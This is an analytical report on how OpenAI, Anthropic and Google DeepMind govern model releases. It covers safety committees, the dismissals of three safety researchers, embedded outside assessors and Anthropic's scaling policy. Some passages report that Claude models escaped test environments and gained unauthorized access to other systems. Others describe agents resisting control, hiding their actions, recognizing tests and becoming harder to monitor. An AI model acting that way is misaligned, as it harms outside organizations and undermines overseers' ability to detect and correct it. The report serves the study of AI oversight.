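The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release only if its members find out that something is wrong, and they depend heavily on briefings from OpenAI's executives. In the autumn of 2026, they gained other possible sources of information. An AI safety researcher joined the committee, three dismissed employees wrote to it, and OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations examine some of its unreleased models.

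### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". If the four earlier members all stayed, the committee now has five and can no longer split evenly when everyone votes.

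In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he took the seat. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

Christiano's argument starts with AI that can do all the work of AI research. Such systems could improve the next generation of automated researchers, which would improve the one after. OpenAI had predicted that it might have this capability within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. If the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, he thinks the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Companies also train AI agents to collect as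 much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to resist human control and hide what they are doing. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

He did not believe that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members, the board and OpenAI's leadership took the issues.

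A director with these views and this background is harder to reassure with a short summary of test results, because he knows what else to ask for. But the danger he describes would arise largely inside the company, while models are training or doing research, and the committee's explicit power is to halt releases.

Christiano, like Zico Kolter, is only an observer on the company's board, so the committee's two machine learning researchers have no vote on it. The three members with board votes come from business, law and the military.

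He is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he won't judge OpenAI's models for the government while overseeing the company for the Foundation. The recusals presumably also prevent him from learning through his government job how OpenAI's models performed in official tests. The Foundation did not announce any recusals from his committee work, so a dispute between OpenAI and the government could put him in an awkward position.

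Christiano arrived six days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. He was on the committee when the company paused training later that month and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI has not said whether he influenced either decision.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. On October 8 they published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals bore directly on those bodies' responsibility for safety.

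All three had worked on problems that the directors would need to understand. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had also studied why Astra-class models had become less "monitorable", meaning their misbehavior was harder to detect by reading their chain of thought. Balesni worked on monitorability and alignment tests, and Wang helped lead the safety case program.

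Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He answered that "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for spending several months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

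Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep their models monitorable. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

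Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and could not remove it herself. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about less monitorable model designs. They had heard rumors that a "board-level memo" had been shared, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

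They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to limit them. They also recommended that it not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring them. They said it should protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, and spell out how employees may work with outside organizations.

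### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a story carried by KJZZ, OpenAI said all three researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

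Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no more specific reason for the firings. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy but leaves outsiders unable to check the most serious accusation.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, or that it cited their handling of information. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether they broke any policy, how clear the policies were, and whether their safety work was the real reason. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say staff were still developing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a rule and still be dismissed mainly for another reason. The researchers have an obvious interest in their version, and OpenAI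 has not published its investigation file.

The two sides seemed closer on the recommendations. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with them, and the October 9 note repeated the commitment to embedding outside assessors. On monitorability, however, OpenAI agreed only that preserving it requires an industry-wide commitment that includes OpenAI. The researchers had asked for industry coordination and also for OpenAI itself to stop making models harder to monitor. A company could accept the first request and wait for its rivals before acting on the second.

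These replies came from management, although the researchers had written to the committee. It isn't clear whether the committee answered them privately or examined the dismissals. As directors of the company, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman could have asked for the investigation file. Kolter and Christiano, as observers, would have had a weaker claim to it.

### How staff can reach the committee

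In 2024, OpenAI promised contact with "representatives" of its technical teams but did not say whether management would choose them. At least some contact seems to have been more direct, if Balesni discussed his work with board members as claimed in the letter. The three also wrote to the committee after leaving.

Employees can propose incidents for publication under OpenAI's new disclosure process, but disputes go to the Safety Advisory Group, not the committee. It is unclear whether OpenAI's internal policies give staff a protected way to reach the committee, like the anonymous complaints that audit committees must accept.

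A good formal route for raising concerns would not help much if employees were afraid to use it. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI denies this and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The dismissals could still discourage employees who do not know which version to believe, especially if their work involves outside groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the case had also drawn lawmakers' attention.

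The committee may also have fewer senior safety staff to consult. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, announced his departure in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left soon afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. OpenAI was moving safety work closer to the teams that build its models. This can help researchers find problems early, but it could also leave the directors with fewer people to consult whose managers are not responsible for the model.

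### The four outside assessors

On September 12, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" inside OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles give a company time to fix problems before publication and allow it to request redactions.

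OpenAI named the first embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety, which it signed in September.

| Assessor | Task | Planned length | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | The public, in two reports |
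| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not established | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | The committee, in full; the public, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Not established | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

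The assessors will see much more than the public does. ITPro quoted OpenAI as saying it would share resources according to each group's needs, including saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, monitoring systems and training data. The assessors will also have more time than the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that those researchers spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

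Apollo's work could be particularly useful to the committee. Its six-person team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. If the team found that models had attempted it during internal use, the directors would see why they needed the power to halt models at that stage.

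Goodfire's role is less independent. The newsletter thezvi compared it to contract work for OpenAI and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's results may improve OpenAI's safety work, but they will go first to the people whose work the committee oversees.

### Staff interviews, redactions and disputes

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to. If another employee approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. But under this rule, an employee could hardly pass on a worry without managers knowing.

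Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar restrictions on Transluce's work. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access, although Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and takes no payment, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

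Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to its OpenAI contact, then to executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. It will also give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. Management can therefore cut material from the public version but not from the one the directors read. If Transluce appealed a refusal of access, the directors would also learn what management did not want outsiders to see. Transluce did not say whether the committee's decision in a dispute would bind OpenAI's executives.

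Under these terms, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal-only model, it could tell the committee but not the public, and the committee might then have to persuade management to act. Transluce's subject is still well chosen, because the committee relies on alignment tests when it reviews a release, and OpenAI qualified some of its own results for GPT-6 Astra only after launch. With a start in early December, Transluce's six weeks will end around the middle of January 2027, too late for its findings to inform any release in 2026.

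### The distance from Altman's pledge

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Korbak described Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

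Critics also object to the narrow scope of the assessments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would cover less than METR had proposed, and a second METR assessment still depends on agreement about its scope. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argued that OpenAI has more say over what the assessors examine than an independent investigation would allow. thezvi welcomed the four projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI's September principles had included such a check, asking assessors to examine whether teams kept to the conditions of their safety cases.

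This omission matters more to the committee than the lack of Slack access would on its own. Before the Hugging Face attack, responders advised that stopping the tests was "not required", which is advice directors would want to hear about. A review of how teams make such decisions might uncover it, especially if the reviewers could read staff messages, but an assessment of a model's behavior probably wouldn't.

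In its defense, OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Starting with short projects is reasonable when outsiders are handling unreleased models, and the company has called this a first phase. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and Transluce says it does not have that.

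The committee could ask for its own evaluators to answer questions written by the directors, without waiting for OpenAI to widen the program. It could do this through the Foundation's right to staff and resources under the 2025 agreements. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

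## Anthropic: an executive decision with board and trust oversight

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who administers the company's safety policy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards. The Trust is a body of independent trustees with the power to elect most of the directors.

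Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) worried that the listing could cloud decisions that might hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who "actually gets to say no" when commercial interests and safety conflict.

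### From a draft report to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones because they might sabotage important work or greatly speed up research. Anthropic must describe what the models can do, what protections it has and how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

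Anthropic's own experts draft the assessment report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for training or release. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decisions and the internal criticism.

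Sending directors the criticism is a useful safeguard because they can see what staff objected to without having to know what to ask for. OpenAI's committee can demand similar documents, but OpenAI's framework doesn't provide for sending them automatically. Anthropic's directors could also intervene, but they would have to reverse a decision management had already made, and the trustees cannot give orders to executives.

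The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant training and release decisions, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. On paper this is a stronger position than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, since that group can only advise the chief executive. But the officer is an employee, and the policy sets no term of office or protection against dismissal. AI Productivity reported after the policy's 2024 revision that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, had taken the post. If he still holds it, two co-founders make the final decision. NPR puts each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it.

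Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for every new model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases one that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For a significantly riskier model that only its staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognizing the risk, and the next Risk Report must review the decision to use the model internally. The policy therefore covers internal deployment more clearly than OpenAI's agreement with California does. However, it requires Anthropic to send Risk Reports to the board and the Trust, but not these separate analyses. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

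### When rivals are the reason to go ahead

Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report in one situation, when a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in management's decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic might admit that the overall danger is high but argue that its own release would add little to it. For example, a Claude model might be able to help a criminal group build a weapon when a rival already sells a model that is just as helpful.

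This rule requires prior approval, and it covers a sensible situation, because companies in a race can justify almost any release by arguing that a rival would do it anyway. But someone has to decide whether that argument played a major role, and the officer who helps make the decision also interprets the policy. The executives could say they would have gone ahead regardless of rivals.

Directors and trustees have some means of noticing when Anthropic relies on a marginal argument. If it does so even partly when the industry's risks are high, the Risk Report must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how much the comparison mattered. A trustee could then object that the argument was more important than management had admitted, but the executives would already have approved the report.

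| Matter | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow | Approve | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
| Risk Report that depends heavily on a comparison with rivals | Approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Management selects | Consulted | Must approve |
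| Additional outside review | Management arranges it | No stated role | Can require it |
| Breach of the policy | The officer is one of the people who receive reports | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious proven breaches | No stated role |

### Who reads and checks the reports

At least 200 employees, less than 4% of a staff of about 5,300, receive the complete Risk Report. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic decided that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Other staff with regular clearance now get a lightly redacted version. The public version can leave out more, although Anthropic must disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly.

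Outside reviewers can see almost all of a report, since Anthropic may redact their copy only for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work cannot have close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic has a week to send reviewers the report after submitting it to the board and the Trust, so their review generally starts after management has decided. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

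Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. Management decides whether the threshold has been reached. The board or the Trust can declare the redactions significant, but that alone does not make outside review compulsory.

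The Trust's right to request a review is more useful, because it applies to any Risk Report and does not depend on either condition. Anthropic added it on April 29, 2026, in version 3.2, along with the Trust's power to approve the reviewers. A review does not stop a release, but it gives the trustees a second opinion from reviewers whom management did not choose alone.

Anthropic has also promised that a third party will review, roughly once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The first four assessments at OpenAI include no such check. Anthropic's third-party review does not judge whether the company's decisions were right, so a badly reasoned release could pass if the required people signed the required documents. Anthropic's own review of the policy's first year found procedural lapses, including evaluations it finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

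All these readers depend on tests that models may recognize as tests. In its draft share-offering prospectus, Anthropic described this possibility as a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess its models' safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An outside reviewer might notice this problem in a report but could not solve it by reading more carefully.

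### How staff report a breach

Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to protect employees from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

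The board gets an update on these reports every quarter, including those Anthropic found unsubstantiated. If an investigation confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. In March 2026 the company published a revised reporting policy that added channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

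These rules are clearer than anything OpenAI has announced about staff access to its committee. However, executives still see most complaints first, and Anthropic does not have to pass any of them to the Trust. The rules guarantee a route to a director only for complaints about the officer, so an employee who thought the chief executive had broken the policy would not have a guaranteed route.

### The board's safety and risk committee

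Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which describes the company's October 2026 filing for its share offering. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Neither is an Anthropic executive. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, Anthropic said when he joined the board, so he is used to an industry where a regulator must approve products before they are sold. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, includes two machine learning researchers.

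Whether the committee can do more than advise depends on its charter. The July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no part in approving Risk Reports, releases or pauses. Any role the policy gives directors belongs to the whole board. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree, so either member could prevent it from objecting to a release.

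Narasimhan and Liddell's committee may become more important because Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026. Signatories aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their committee is an obvious candidate to conduct Anthropic's review.

The board's other arrangements are less independent of management. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors for that work, but exempts a company when one holder controls the election of most of its board. At Anthropic that holder is the Trust. Its control has made it easier for an executive to help choose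 directors, according to The Standard, even though the Trust is meant to be separate from management.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had promised to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. In 2024, Anthropic had described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The promise had some flexibility, since under the May 2025 version of the policy the company could use interim measures to bring the risk down to an acceptable level if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

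Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of what other companies did from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

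Two promises to delay remain, and both apply to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a competitor with weak safety measures is close behind, which is probably when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and a firm promise would be most useful.

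Since its first version in 2023, the policy has required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, management could not have dropped the pledge by itself. The directors would have approved the rewrite after hearing from the trustees, who had no veto. The rule does not require either body to publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone objected.

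The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, gave the change qualified support in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It valued the new reports as a source of transparency, though they still relied largely on self-reporting. It mainly feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

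The case for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge anyway. But a pledge also helps people inside a company who want to stop a release, because they can point to a rule instead of winning the argument again. After February, a director who wanted to wait for better safeguards had to persuade colleagues that waiting was wise, often without being able to say that the policy required it. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it considered that appropriate, but this gave directors no argument for pausing.

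Anthropic had loosened its commitments before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had defined the dangerous capabilities that would require the fourth, but not the detailed warning tests it had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to later revisions. Anthropic had recorded in its March 2025 change log that it was abandoning the promise, which it described as unnecessarily complex.

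The 2024 revision also reduced the board's role in testing. It replaced a system in which directors approved the evaluations in advance, because Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often. The reason was practical, but the change gave directors less direct contact with the evidence.

Not every change favored management, since the Trust gained its powers over outside review two months after the rewrite. But Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February 24 and July 8, and the policy requires only ordinary board approval for a change. When the rules can change this often, a director's willingness to refuse a change probably matters more than the wording of any one version.

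### The summer pauses and the embedded evaluators

In July and August 2026, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its training after Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic reported four such cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

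Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have ordered both measures without asking anyone, but the policy does not show whether they did. The trustees receive regular briefings on training and might have pressed for a pause. The board may also have heard of the incidents, but the policy guarantees it prompt notice only of proven breaches, and a model can escape from a test without any employee breaking a rule.

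OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack suggests that restarting is a harder decision than stopping. Anthropic's policy does not require the board or the Trust to separately approve resuming work after an incident. The next Risk Report must describe any notable departures from the company's stated protections and how they affected overall risk, so directors and trustees would get an account, but possibly months after the work had resumed.

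In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon followed. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted that both companies had committed to independent evaluators before they signed the White House accord. By October, the promise was in Anthropic's prospectus, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The February rewrite made the same division between inspection, which Anthropic will accept alone, and costly restraint, most of which it will not.

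Version 3.4 came two months before the promise, and its rules on outside review cover people who read finished reports. Those rules would suit embedded evaluators well, particularly the requirement that the Trust approve the reviewers. An evaluator inside the company could also examine decisions made between Risk Reports, such as when to restart a paused training run. If management alone chose the evaluators and set their access, they would have less protection than the people who review the company's documents.

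### If the trustees objected to a release

Suppose Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a new model for release, but the trustees think it needs two more months of tests. If the case for release does not depend on rivals, the policy does not require the trustees' consent. The trustees could demand an outside review, but the model could be on sale before the reviewers finished. To stop the release, the trustees would have to persuade the board.

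If all seven directors attended, four could vote to order Amodei to wait. NPR reports that the Trust appoints four directors and that the founders effectively control the choice of the other three. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* instead reports that the Trust elects only three directors outright. The Trust nominates a seventh, but needs the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders expect to control, to appoint or remove that director. If this account is right, the outcome of a disagreement between the founders and the Trust could depend on a director whom both sides had to accept.

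The trustees could also replace directors who refused to act, at least in the seats they fully control. New directors would need time to understand the dispute, and they would owe their duties to the company, not to the Trust. The powers in the prospectus do not let the Trust dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The board could dismiss him with the same four votes.

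Anthropic's seven founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralize the Trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for extra tests. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, which gives them a strong financial interest in the outcome. However, a single founder could block the dissolution, and a shareholder vote would probably take long enough for some of the extra testing to happen.

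### The six questions and the company's case

Anthropic's directors depend less on the chief executive for their appointments than directors of an ordinary company do, although the founders' power to dissolve the Trust limits that independence. Management prepares the internal criticism and regular breach reports that the directors receive. The board can stop a release, but the policy doesn't require anyone to wait for its decision except under the marginal-risk rule. The policy's scope is broad and includes training and internal deployment. It gives the directors no staff or budget of their own, but the Trust can require Anthropic to arrange an outside review.

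Outside enforcement is weak because the policy is voluntary. Anthropic covers legal requirements such as California's AI safety law in separate documents. Its listing makes it easier for stockholders to sue over how directors balance profit and public purpose, because $2 million in shares is now enough. But those stockholders are at least as likely to complain of too much caution as too little. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned them that its purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities. That warning should make suits over excessive caution harder to win.

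Anthropic's case for its design starts from the same lack of outside control. The company's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that its founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful while laws and norms did not yet constrain the companies building it. The founders wanted people without a financial interest to choose the directors, and the trustees hold no equity. Anthropic (2026) called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" in a July announcement.

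The founders also wanted to avoid an upheaval like OpenAI's in November 2023. "Stability is a key," said Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Executives who know the models make the decisions, and trustees with no money at stake influence who supervises them. This is a reasonable way to make a company more careful over several years, but it is less suited to a dispute over an imminent release, because the trustees exercise their main power through board elections.

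The trustees would also need to recognize a dangerous decision. thezvi thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Neil Shah, a global health leader, chairs it, and its other members include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Stubbs should be able to follow a technical argument, and outside reviewers can supply some of the knowledge the others lack. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee.

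## Google DeepMind: internal councils under a parent company's board

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a division of Google, which is owned by the listed company Alphabet. Several internal bodies of executives and staff review its models. Alphabet's board can overrule these bodies, but no published rule requires Google to get the board's consent before releasing a model. The board also oversees Google's search and advertising businesses, YouTube and the self-driving car company Waymo.

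Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $650 million, and the laboratory later tried and failed to win more independence from its owner. On August 5, 2026, co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its head to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Business Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, rather than to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). Hassabis advises on models and research and has few people reporting to him.

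Kavukcuoglu is in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. He took over when the flagship version of the latest Gemini model was already late and investors feared Google was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone in his division who wanted to hold back a model for safety reasons would be asking him to accept further delay.

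### Councils that advise and a forum that approves

The older of the division's two councils is the Responsibility and Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair it together. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's own statement of how it will develop AI, and advises the teams that do the work. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

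Both are internal councils led by executives of the division they review. Ibrahim helps run the business whose projects her council reviews, and Legg helps set its research direction. They can raise a problem months before a launch, but they depend on Pichai and his deputies for their jobs and would be judging the work of close colleagues.

Google (2026) reported in February that another internal body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases. The same report describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, which advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks.

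The Futures Council comes closest to linking the laboratory with Alphabet's directors, but it is not a board committee. Executives sit on it alongside directors, and it only makes recommendations. The directors' presence does not guarantee independence, since Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are also Alphabet directors.

| Body | Who sits on it | Part in a model release |
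|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Led by two Google DeepMind executives | Evaluates projects and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist | No published power to approve or block |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google managers and Alphabet directors | Recommends on long-term questions |
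| Risk and Compliance Committee | Three independent Alphabet directors | Oversees company-wide risks |
| Alphabet's board | Ten directors, seven of them independent | Can overrule management |

### Who accepts the risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) contains the company's rules for dangerous models. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that escape human control. For most of these dangers, Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For some dangers, it also tracks lower levels, at which the harm could be significant but not severe.

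Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. If the model has reached one, they add safeguards and write an assessment of the remaining risk. For a critical level, they must also supply a safety case. The release can go ahead "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

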